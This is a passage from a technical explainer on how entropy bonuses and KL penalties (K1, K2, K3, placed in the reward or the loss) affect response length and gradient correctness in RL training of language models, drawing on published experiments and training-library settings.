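A good reward model would score most of those strings badly, but there can be enough of them to outweigh their low scores. Suppose one excellent answer scores 10 points more than random text, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The optimal policy makes that answer $e^{1000}$ times as likely as any particular random string. But there are about $e^{1001}$ strings of 84 tokens, so if the length limit is much above 84 tokens, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on long nonsense.

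A similar count appears in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025), which bounds how far a policy trained with a whole-answer entropy bonus can fall short of the best possible score. One term in the bound is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the ratio of maximum-length strings to optimal ones. When optimal answers are rare, this term grows roughly in proportion to the maximum length.

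Real training starts from a pretrained model and stops long before such an optimum, so the direction of the updates matters more. Shen derives the gradient of whole-answer entropy, which weights each token by its own surprise plus the surprise of every later token. In the earlier Paris example, the four surprises were 0.51, 0.92, 0.22 and 0.69, so the weights (before multiplying by $\alpha$ and subtracting a baseline) are 2.34, 1.83, 0.92 and 0.69. The weight on a token that leads to a long continuation includes many surprises, whereas the weight on EOS includes only its own.

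Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tried replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They expected the policy to raise the bonus by writing more, so they divided each answer's total surprise by its length. Their experiments therefore don't show how much the undivided bonus would lengthen answers. The paper reports rewards, win rates and KL, but not answer lengths.

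Even with the division, the bonus was a poor substitute for a KL penalty. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the summarisation task of Stiennon and colleagues. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where training with a KL penalty worked well, every model with the entropy bonus soon over-optimised the reward model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model also did so at lower learning rates, with every coefficient they tried. They ran each setting only once. They argue that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and so pulls it back, while the entropy bonus grows as the policy's answers become less probable and so does not. Without the division, the bonus would also grow as answers got longer, and would not pull their length back.

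Reversing the sign of the entropy bonus gives a length penalty. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses the negative of the summed token entropy as a reward to shorten a model's reasoning, alongside a penalty proportional to the number of tokens.

### Adding a KL penalty

A KL penalty brings the reference model back and limits how much the entropy bonus can lengthen answers. With both terms, training maximises

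$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \alpha H(\pi).$$

Because $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is already an entropy bonus with coefficient $\beta$ plus the average of $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, this equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big] + (\alpha+\beta)\,H(\pi).$$

This is the whole-answer entropy problem again, with coefficient $\alpha+\beta$ and with $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ added to the score. Its optimum is

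$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\,e^{R(x,y)/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) has an optimum of the same form, but it shrinks the entropy part of the KL to make the policy more decisive. Its exponent on the reference probability is therefore above one, whereas a positive entropy bonus makes the exponent less than one.

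An exponent below one flattens the reference distribution, raising the probability of the least likely answers by the largest factor. A long answer's probability is a product of many token probabilities, so it tends to be small, and flattening therefore favours long answers.

Suppose all answers score the same, and the reference model stops with probability 0.1 at every step and otherwise writes one of two tokens, with probability 0.45 each. Its answers average 9 content tokens. One more token multiplies an answer's reference probability by 0.45 and doubles the number of possible answers, so each length is $2\times0.45 = 0.9$ times as likely as the one before. Raising the reference probabilities to the power 0.9 changes this ratio to $2\times0.45^{0.9} = 0.975$, and the average length rises to about 39.

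| $\alpha$ as a share of $\beta$ | Exponent | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9 |
| 5% | 0.952 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.909 | 30 |
| 11% | 0.900 | 39 |
| 14% | 0.877 | 137 |
| 15% | 0.870 | about 830 |
| above 15.2% | below 0.868 | runs to the limit |

The ratio reaches one at an exponent of about 0.868. Below that exponent, every length is more likely than the one before, and only the token limit keeps answers finite. The change is abrupt, so a designer who chose $\alpha$ by trying a few small values might see little effect on length until $\alpha$ was close to the threshold.

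The direction of the effect isn't specific to this example, though the exact threshold depends on the reference model. When scores are equal, the optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{(1-c)S}$, up to a constant, where $c$ is the exponent and $S$ is the answer's total surprise under the reference model. If that surprise averages 0.3 nats per token and varies little among answers of the same length, a 1,000-token answer has 150 nats more surprise than a 500-token one. With $\alpha$ at 1% of $\beta$, this difference multiplies the odds of the longer length by about 4.4. If the reference model wrote the two lengths equally often, the optimal policy would write the longer one 82% of the time.

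Çağatan and Akgün remark that a reference policy counteracts the length effect of entropy. This is consistent with the formula when the KL penalty is the only regulariser, because the exponent is then one and the policy keeps the reference's lengths if scores are unrelated to length. Adding any whole-answer entropy bonus shifts the distribution towards answers with more total surprise.

### Entropy only at the current prefix

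In PPO, the entropy bonus is usually a separate term in the loss. Training computes the next-token entropy at each prefix the policy has just visited and differentiates it. The resulting gradient spreads out the distribution at each prefix but doesn't account for how a token choice affects which prefixes come later, so the update doesn't favour continuing over stopping as a way to collect more bonus.

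The same update can also be applied through the advantage. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the sampled token's log probability from that token's advantage. For a given prefix, this is exactly equivalent to an explicit entropy bonus, and it avoids computing the entropy over the whole vocabulary. In the Paris example, the word "It" would get a weight of 0.51, its own surprise, instead of the 2.34 it gets from the whole-answer bonus. The effect on length therefore depends on whether later surprises enter the weight on earlier tokens, which moving the bonus from the loss to the advantage doesn't by itself change.

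The local bonus still changes the probability of EOS. A language model first gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Write $z_a$ for the logit of token $a$. At a single prefix, the derivative of the entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a)\,\big(-\log\pi(a) - H\big).$$

The entropy bonus raises a token's logit if the token's surprise is greater than the entropy $H$, and lowers it if the surprise is smaller. It therefore raises the EOS logit when the probability of EOS is less than $e^{-H}$.

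In mid-sentence, EOS might have probability 0.001, with five other tokens sharing the rest equally. The surprise of EOS is then 6.91 nats, which is above the entropy of 1.62 nats, so the bonus raises the probability of EOS and favours stopping. At the end of a finished answer, EOS might have probability 0.95, with ten other tokens sharing the remaining 0.05 equally. The surprise of EOS is then 0.05 nats, which is below the entropy of 0.31 nats, so the bonus lowers the probability of EOS and favours continuing.

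The push at the ending is about 0.25, compared with 0.005 mid-sentence. But an answer has many mid-sentence prefixes and few natural endings, and they all share the same model parameters. We can't determine the net effect on length from the formula without knowing how often the policy visits each kind of prefix.

Suppose the entropy bonus and the KL penalty act only at the current prefix, with the two-token reference from the previous example and $\alpha$ again at 11% of $\beta$. The best distribution at each prefix is then the reference's next-token distribution raised to the power 0.9 and rescaled. This raises the probability of EOS from 0.1 to 0.114 and reduces the average length from 9 to 7.7. With the same coefficients, the whole-answer version lowers the probability of EOS to 0.025 and increases the average length to 39.

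A very strong local bonus can reverse the effect again, because it drives each next-token distribution towards uniform. In the two-token example, that gives EOS a probability of 1/3 and shortens the average answer to 2 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, however, EOS would have a probability of 1/150,000, and nearly every answer would reach any ordinary length limit. A bonus that at first raises a small EOS probability may therefore later lower it if the policy becomes random enough.

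### The same distinction in robot control

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, separated the two kinds of entropy bonus in soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method for tasks such as controlling robots. SAC adds future entropy to the return, which they call the *entropy reward*, and adds the current state's entropy when it updates the policy, which they call the *entropy cost*. The entropy reward stops when the episode ends, so it can bias episode length in the same way as the rewards in imitation learning, an effect they call reward inflation.

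Their simplest test is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left, loses 0.05 per step, and ends the episode by reaching the right-hand end. A random policy has an entropy of about 0.7, so with a coefficient of 0.2 it earns an entropy bonus of 0.14 per step. The net reward per step is then +0.09, so the agent does better by never finishing. With the coefficient fixed, SAC made hardly any progress over nine random seeds.

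Two variants avoided the problem and learned the task. One dropped the entropy reward and kept only the entropy cost. The other subtracted a running average from the entropy reward, so that an ordinary step earned almost none. When Yu and colleagues let SAC adjust its own coefficient, it also learned the task, but needed more training. In a version of the chain where episodes never end, all three methods did equally well, as one would expect if termination caused the problem.

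The effect also appeared in a simulated two-legged robot that was supposed to walk forward. After about a million steps of training with SAC, the robot learned to do the splits and stay there, and most episodes ran to the limit of 1,600 steps. The coefficient had decayed by about training step 1.2 million, but the robot was still doing this at step 2 million.

These tasks have continuous actions, and the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. When it is negative, the entropy reward would favour ending early. Tokens are discrete, so their entropy cannot be negative, and reward inflation in text can only favour continuing. The variant with only the entropy cost most resembles the usual language-model bonus. Its success on the chain supports the idea that such a bonus doesn't create the same incentive to avoid ending, though the chain has nothing like an EOS token in a vocabulary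 of 150,000.

### Language-model experiments that measured length

There is little direct evidence from language models. Shen measured response length during training on mathematics problems, as did Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning with Exploration*. Both studies used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method related to PPO that samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

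Shen compared plain GRPO with two versions that add an entropy bonus to the loss. The first uses the ordinary bonus with a fixed coefficient. The second, AEnt, computes entropy after discarding the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary and rescaling the remaining probabilities. It adjusts its coefficient to keep that entropy within a chosen range. Shen trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer, and a distilled reasoning model of the same size with a limit of 7,168.

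Both bonuses made answers slightly longer in the middle and late stages of training. Shen suggests that the bonus leaves the model less certain, so it tends to keep writing. Answers would also get longer if the bonus lowered the probability of EOS at natural endings, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The ordinary bonus barely changed accuracy. The Qwen mathematics model averaged 45.0% over six benchmarks with plain GRPO, 45.2% with the ordinary bonus and 46.8% with AEnt.

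In a further test with AEnt's coefficient held constant, entropy rose sharply partway through training, and answers became much longer, with repeated reasoning patterns that did not improve the score. The adaptive coefficient prevented both increases at similar accuracy. This is the clearest case of an entropy bonus in the loss leading to longer answers, but entropy was out of control in that run, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a small, stable bonus.

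Cheng and colleagues compared an ordinary entropy regulariser with a method that adds a positive term to each token's advantage. The term is $\alpha$ times the entropy at that token's prefix, capped at half the absolute value of the original advantage so that a negative advantage stays negative. They treat the entropy as a constant when computing the gradient.

On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain GRPO's answers grew until about step 1,000 and then became slightly shorter. With the entropy-based advantage, they kept growing and ended up longer than with either plain GRPO or the entropy regulariser. On test problems, the entropy-based advantage also produced much longer answers than plain GRPO without more repetition. In one example, plain GRPO gave a wrong answer in 725 tokens, while GRPO with the entropy-based advantage gave a correct one in 3,023.

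The entropy bonus in the comparison was the regulariser, and it did not produce the longest answers, so the result is not evidence that entropy bonuses lengthen answers. The entropy-based advantage also didn't make the policy more random. At step 2,000, average token entropy was 0.17 with that advantage and 0.34 with plain GRPO, whereas the regularised run's entropy spiked after step 1,500.

The entropy at a prefix doesn't depend on which token the policy samples there, so adding it to the advantage leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, just as subtracting a baseline does. The cap is an exception because it depends on how the sampled answer scored. The longer answers in this experiment can't come from a simple reward for visiting high-entropy prefixes. Cheng and colleagues attribute them to more reflection and checking, which tend to occur where entropy is high.

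Average entropy per token is a poor guide to the entropy of a whole answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that an average over tokens differs from the response-level sum. If the two example answers had the average entropies from step 2,000, the short one would total about 247 nats and the long one about 514, even though the policy that produced the long one would have half the entropy per token.

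*PEAR* (2025) found that higher average entropy goes with longer responses in every reasoning model family and benchmark it examined. This is a correlation across existing models, so it doesn't show that adding an entropy bonus lengthens responses. Harder problems, for instance, could raise both entropy and length.

### Experiments that measured only accuracy and entropy

Two further papers argue that an entropy bonus does more harm when answers are long, which is a different claim from the bonus making answers long. Only the first, *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tests this by varying the maximum generation length under an ordinary entropy bonus in the loss. It also varies the bonus coefficient, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PPO and no KL penalty.

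Small entropy bonuses, with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001, improved accuracy when the token limit was short (512 tokens on the MATH problem set and 32 on Countdown, a number puzzle). At limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every coefficient tested reduced MATH accuracy. On Countdown, a coefficient of 0.01 reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512, almost all of the baseline's accuracy.

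Huang and colleagues explain this as an accumulation of small errors. If the bonus moves a probability of $\varepsilon$ to invalid tokens at every step, an answer of $T$ tokens avoids them all with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this probability is 95% over 512 tokens and 44% over 8,192. The model is crude because it assumes that a single invalid token ruins the answer, but it fits the gains at short limits and losses at long ones.

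They reported accuracy, reward and the average probability of the most likely token, but not response length. Accuracy could have dropped because answers went wrong, stopped too soon or hit the length limit, and we can't tell which from these measurements.

Their proposed remedy restricts the bonus to plausible tokens, either the two most likely or the smallest set with 99% of the probability. In mid-sentence, EOS usually falls outside this set, so the bonus no longer raises its logit. When EOS is one of the two most likely tokens, the two-token version raises its logit if EOS is second and lowers it if EOS is first. The restricted bonus could therefore still make answers longer or shorter.

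Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, make a related argument about vocabulary size. The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability contains the factor $1+\log\pi(a)$, which is large in magnitude for improbable tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens have a probability above one in a million at a typical step. Hu and colleagues sum the factor's magnitude over the improbable tokens and note that, because the bonus applies it at every step, the total grows with trace length times vocabulary size.

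That total overstates the effect on the model's parameters. The derivative with respect to a token's logit multiplies the surprise by the token's probability, so any one token with a tiny probability gets a tiny gradient. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure omits this factor, and describe the measure as a diagnostic of the objective, not of the resulting update.

They did test the effect of the improbable tokens. A distilled 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 57.92% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition after plain GRPO, 53.23% with an entropy bonus over the full vocabulary, and 58.13% with the bonus restricted to the likely tokens. This supports their account of where the harm comes from. However, the competition has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to about one and a half problems, and they did not repeat the training with different seeds.

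They also varied the trace limit from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, but only for their own method, which combines a small entropy bonus on ordinary prompts with an entropy penalty on prompts that contain a random seed. Its improvement at longer limits doesn't show whether an ordinary bonus becomes more harmful there.

Hu and colleagues reported accuracy and entropy but not response length, which can be estimated for one of their runs. In that run, an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.05 drove the policy to a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If EOS has the same probability as each of the other 152,063 tokens, about 95% of answers will reach a limit of 8,192 tokens without stopping.

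## What changes when the KL term is in the loss and not in the reward?

When the KL term is moved from the reward to the loss, training no longer penalizes a token for divergence later in the answer, so it no longer favors stopping early to avoid those penalties. The term still pulls the probability of EOS towards the reference model's at every prefix, which can keep answers near the reference's length.

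PPO traditionally subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, as Lambert explains. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model trained with GRPO, argues that PPO's version penalises the cumulative KL, which "may implicitly penalize the length of the response" and so keep it from growing. The accompanying experiment compares the two algorithms' performance on MATH but not the length of their answers.

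### Three estimates of the KL

The three common estimates of the KL at a prefix are all functions of the sampled token's log-ratio:

$$k_1 = \ell_t, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12\,\ell_t^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\ell_t} - 1 + \ell_t.$$

Here $e^{-\ell_t}$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. K1 and K3 average to exactly the KL, while K2 averages to roughly the KL when the two models are close. K3 is K1 plus a term that averages to zero and usually cancels some of K1's noise.

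*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) compares the K1, K2 and K3 estimators on a small problem with known answers. With few samples, K2 and K3 had smaller errors than K1. With many samples, K2's error was larger because it is biased. These results are about estimating the value of the KL, but training uses its gradient, and a good estimate of the value can have a useless gradient.

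### Two parts of the gradient

Let $k(y)$ be the estimate for a whole answer, the sum of its token estimates. Its average is $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,k(y)$, and both factors depend on the policy's parameters. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k(y)\big]}_{\text{kept by the loss placement}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{kept by the reward placement}}.$$

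The first term describes how the estimate changes for a fixed answer, and the second how the average changes because the policy writes different answers.

When the KL estimate is in the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first term, because it treats the sampled tokens as fixed. When the estimate is in the reward, training computes only the second term, because the reward is a fixed number that weights the log-probability gradient. Shah and colleagues use this decomposition to compare the two placements.

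Both terms can be written as a weight on each token's log-probability gradient. In the reward, the penalties on earlier tokens drop out, as in any policy gradient, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{u=t}^{T} k_u\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t).$$

In the loss, the weight is the derivative of the token's own estimate with respect to its log-ratio:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} k'(\ell_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t), \qquad k_1' = 1,\quad k_2' = \ell_t,\quad k_3' = 1 - e^{-\ell_t}.$$

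Training subtracts $\beta$ times one of these expressions, so a positive weight makes the token less likely. Only the first expression has an inner sum that runs to the end of the answer.

The table applies both formulas to the earlier answer "It is Paris", before multiplying by $\beta$ or subtracting a baseline.

| Token | Log-ratio | K1 in reward | K3 in reward | K1 in loss | K2 in loss | K3 in loss |
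|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| is | −0.22 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| Paris | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| EOS | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The policy assigns a lower probability to "is" than the reference model does, so K2 and K3 in the loss make it more likely. K1 in the reward makes it less likely, because the tokens that follow it, "Paris" and EOS, both have positive log-ratios.

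### The decision to stop

When the KL penalty is in the reward, the return for a token that continues the answer includes every later penalty, while the return for EOS includes none of them. When the penalty is in the loss, each token's weight depends only on its own probabilities at that prefix, whether it is EOS or a token that continues the answer.

In the earlier example with answers of 100 or 200 tokens, continuing past 100 tokens adds 1 nat of drift. When the penalty was in the reward and the scores were equal, this drift lowered the probability of continuing from 0.50 to 0.27. With the KL term in the loss, the only correction at this prefix pulls that probability back to the reference's 0.50, however much the later tokens drift.

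The scores need not be equal. Let $p$ be the probability of continuing and $\Delta$ the extra score of the long answer. Setting the expected update at this prefix to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\Delta}{\beta} - 1, \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\Delta}{\beta}, \qquad \frac{p-0.5}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

for K1 in the reward, K2 in the loss and K3 in the loss respectively.

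| Extra score of the long answer, divided by $\beta$ | K1 in reward | K2 in loss | K3 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.98 |

Putting the KL term in the loss doesn't always allow longer answers. When long answers score much better, K3 in the loss restrains them most in this example, because it heavily penalizes making an answer rare if the reference model writes it often. The comparison also depends on total drift. If continuing added 4 nats instead of 1, as it would for 4,000 more reasoning tokens at 0.001 nats each, K1 in the reward would give 0.73 in the third row, well below K3's 0.91. The argument in *DeepSeek-R1* therefore holds best for long answers whose drift per token doesn't shrink.

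The example holds the drift fixed. In a real model, a long answer also contributes more corrections to the shared parameters, which could reduce the drift or indirectly change the probability of stopping.

### K1 and K3 in each placement

Shah and colleagues analyse four combinations, assuming that the policy trains on its own fresh samples.

**K1 in the reward** gives the right gradient, as noted earlier, because the part it leaves out averages zero.

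**K1 in the loss** gives no regularisation at all. Every token gets a weight of 1, and the gradient of a log probability averages zero over the tokens the policy might sample. The reference model has dropped out completely, so the term only adds noise. (This relies on adding up the token terms without dividing by each answer's length.)

**K3 in the loss** does regularise, but it uses a different divergence. The average of its weight times the gradient is

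$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_t)\Big(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t)}{\pi(a\mid s_t)}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s_t) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big).$$

This is the forward KL (Tang and Munos call it the reverse KL), which averages over the reference model's tokens instead of the policy's. The prefixes still come from the policy, so summing the per-token gradients over an answer doesn't give the gradient of any forward KL between distributions over whole answers.

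Tang and Munos show that this regularisation is accidental. The extra term in K3 reduces noise, and multiplying it by any constant $\lambda$ leaves an unbiased estimate of the KL. But it also multiplies the expected gradient of the KL loss by $\lambda$, so the regularisation disappears at $\lambda = 0$. When they trained a policy on a reward with K3 in the loss, on a problem with 100 possible outcomes, it converged to a different optimum from the $\pi^*$ of the usual objective.

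**K3 in the reward** is biased, and the bias comes only from the current token. To see why, write $k_3 = \ell_u + (r_u - 1)$, where $r_u = e^{-\ell_u}$. At any later prefix, the average of the extra term is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_u)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_u)}{\pi(a\mid s_u)} - 1 = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

This is true whichever token the policy chose earlier, so a later token adds the same expected penalty under K3 as under K1, which is the KL at its prefix. The sampled penalties can still differ, as they do in the Paris table. The token's own penalty has a different effect because the extra term and the gradient depend on the same sampled token, and their product averages to minus the gradient of the forward KL. K3 in the reward therefore reduces the usual KL over the whole answer while increasing the forward KL at each visited prefix.

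This result depends on the −1. Shah and colleagues leave it out of their written gradient, which makes no difference if all answers have the same length. If lengths vary, an implementation without the −1 would add an ordinary length penalty of $\beta$ per token, because $r_u$ alone averages 1 at every token.

K3 in the reward thus keeps the full incentive to avoid future drift but loses the restraint on the current choice. When the policy is close to the reference, the forward and usual KL have almost the same gradient, so they nearly cancel at the current token. Further away, the net effect pushes the policy away from the reference. Suppose the policy in the two-length example has lowered the probability of continuing from 0.50 to 0.05. K1 gives the continuing token a penalty of −2.3, which pushes that probability back up, while K3 gives it a penalty of +6.7, which pushes the probability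 down further. If both lengths score equally, the expected update keeps lowering the probability of continuing, and the policy moves towards always stopping after 100 tokens.

Using the same KL estimate in both the reward and the loss restores both parts of the gradient. With K3, the forward KL gradient from the loss cancels the bias from the reward, so the gradient for the whole answer is correct.

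### K2 and the missing future terms

K2 is a biased estimate of the KL's value, but its gradient, $\ell\,\nabla\log\pi$, has the form of the true gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that K2 in the loss is equivalent to K1 in the reward. *$f$-Trajectory Balance* (2026) builds a training loss on the same property.

The equivalence holds when the whole answer counts as one action, as in Liu and colleagues' proof. K2 is then half the square of the total log-ratio, and every token's weight is that total. If an implementation instead squares each token's log-ratio and adds the results, each token's weight is only its own log-ratio. The two versions affect length differently, even though both are called K2 in the loss.

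Tang and Munos make this point for token-level losses in general. The full gradient of the KL over an answer splits into

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ell_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{u>t}\ell_u\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The first sum corrects each prefix, and the second accounts for how a token affects which prefixes come later. A token-level loss can recover at most the first sum.

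The choice between K2 and K3 in a token-level loss also affects how strongly training corrects the probability of EOS. The next table shows this for the case where the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The average pull is the size of the expected gradient on the EOS logit, before multiplying by $\beta$.

| EOS probability, reference and policy | Weight if the policy samples EOS, K2 | The same, K3 | Average pull towards the reference, K2 | The same, K3 |
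|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.003 | −4.6 | −99 | 0.015 | 0.297 |
| 0.001 and 0.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the policy now almost never stops at a natural ending, and K3 pulls it back about 20 times as hard as K2. In the second row, the policy often stops where the reference rarely would, and K3 pulls less than a third as hard as K2. K3 in the loss is therefore better at preventing runaway length than premature stopping. But nearly all of its pull in the first row comes from the 3 in 1,000 visits where the policy samples EOS, so the correction comes in rare, very large updates.

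Liu and colleagues compared K2 and K3 in the loss on mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and a $\beta$ of 0.5. Rewards and response lengths varied less with K2, and the policy stayed closer to the reference. This is consistent with K3's rare corrections being noisy, although the experiment doesn't isolate the EOS token.

### Training results

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They trained the policy only on fresh samples and limited answers to 1,024 tokens. Each answer's baseline was the average score of the other answers to the same prompt.

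| Combination | Gradient for the whole answer | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in loss | Zero on average | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| K3 in loss | Biased | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the run at 0.1. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as training without a KL term, as expected from the zero gradient. Liu and colleagues also found almost no difference between K1 in the loss and no KL term, and their runs stayed stable. The added noise evidently destabilizes training more in some set-ups than in others.

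K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference at the current token, so one would expect the collapse. Shah and colleagues attribute it to high bias and variance. The two-length example suggests that the collapsed policies wrote short answers, but they don't report whether this happened.

Of the two stable combinations, K1 in the reward gave better models. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, these were its average relative improvements over K3 in the loss:

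| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

For both combinations, a lower $\beta$ gave higher accuracy. The same $\beta$ doesn't restrain the policy equally in the two placements, so some of the accuracy gap could come from the penalty's strength rather than its form. Shah and colleagues found lower entropy with K1 in the reward and lower forward KL with K3 in the loss, but concluded that neither explained the gap.

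A further test supports the gradient analysis more directly. Qwen2.5-7B was trained for 150 steps with either K1 or K3 in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient in either case. Both runs did better than training with K3 in the loss alone. Training had collapsed with K3 only in the reward, so adding the missing part of the gradient made the same estimate usable.

Tang and Munos plotted reward against the KL the policy had reached, to avoid the problem of comparing runs at equal values of $\beta$. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with a $\beta$ of 0.001. K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient produced similar curves. They attribute this to the policy staying close to the reference, where the forward KL and the usual KL are nearly equal.

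The difference was large when the policy started far from the reference. This was tested in on-policy distillation, where a student trains on its own outputs to match a teacher. The student had 8 billion parameters, and the reference was a 70-billion-parameter model. K3 in the loss reduced the KL only a little. The correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and gradients that included the future terms reduced it faster still, so the future terms matter in practice, at least when drift is large.

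### Samples from an older policy

Many training runs collect a large batch of answers and then make several updates, so later updates use answers from an older version of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The standard correction multiplies each term by the importance weight $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which accounts for how much more or less often the current policy would sample each token. According to Liu and colleagues, PPO's clipped objective applies this weight to a KL penalty in the reward, but implementations that put the KL estimate in the loss commonly omit it.

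Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identified the missing weight in GRPO and proposed using $w\,k_3$ instead of $k_3$. This changes the gradient even for fresh samples, when $w$ equals 1. The weight depends on the current policy's parameters, so the product rule gives

$$\nabla(w\,k_3) = w\,\big(k_3 + k_3'\big)\,\nabla\log\pi = w\,\ell_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t).$$

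The corrected K3 therefore has the same gradient as token-level K2, multiplied by $w$. It penalizes the usual KL instead of the forward KL, and its weight on a rare token no longer grows in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. But the derivative still involves only the current token's KL, so the correction doesn't penalize a token for its effect on the KL at later tokens.

Zhang and colleagues' full method improved accuracy on AIME problems by up to 6 percentage points over DAPO. It also changed the clipping and periodically updated the reference model, so the result doesn't show how much the KL weight contributed.

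*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) used the same correction to train a large released model. The report says the correction makes training more stable, because uncorrected K3 gives a very large weight to tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model, and the noisy updates accumulate. It calls the corrected estimate unbiased, which is true of the KL at each prefix but not of the KL over whole answers. Training on reasoning and agent tasks also included an explicit length penalty, so the model's response lengths wouldn't show the effect of the correction.

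Correcting the gradient for whole answers is harder because it requires the product of the importance weights over all tokens, which becomes very noisy for long answers. Shah and colleagues therefore compared the usual approximations in asynchronous training, where the policy that generates the answers can be 5 to 20 updates behind. On Countdown, with a $\beta$ of 0.005, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised runs that were unstable without a KL term. On MATH, where they also tested the final models, K1 in the reward again did better.

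Other developers have dropped the KL term. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models train without it. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version sets $\beta$ to zero. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

### Selecting the placement in software

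Shah and colleagues list the settings that put K1 in the reward in three widely used libraries.

| Library | Settings for K1 in the reward |
|---|---|
| VeRL | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `--kl_estimator k1`, without `--use_kl_loss` |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

In OpenRLHF, adding `--use_kl_loss` moves the KL estimate to the loss. K1 has no regularising effect there, so a run that used K1 in the reward also needs a different estimator. Open Instruct, another training library, applies a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 directly in the loss, according to Lambert. The logged KL doesn't show whether the term is in the reward or the loss, because the same estimate can appear in the logs regardless of which part of its gradient is used for training.

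### Response lengths with and without a KL term

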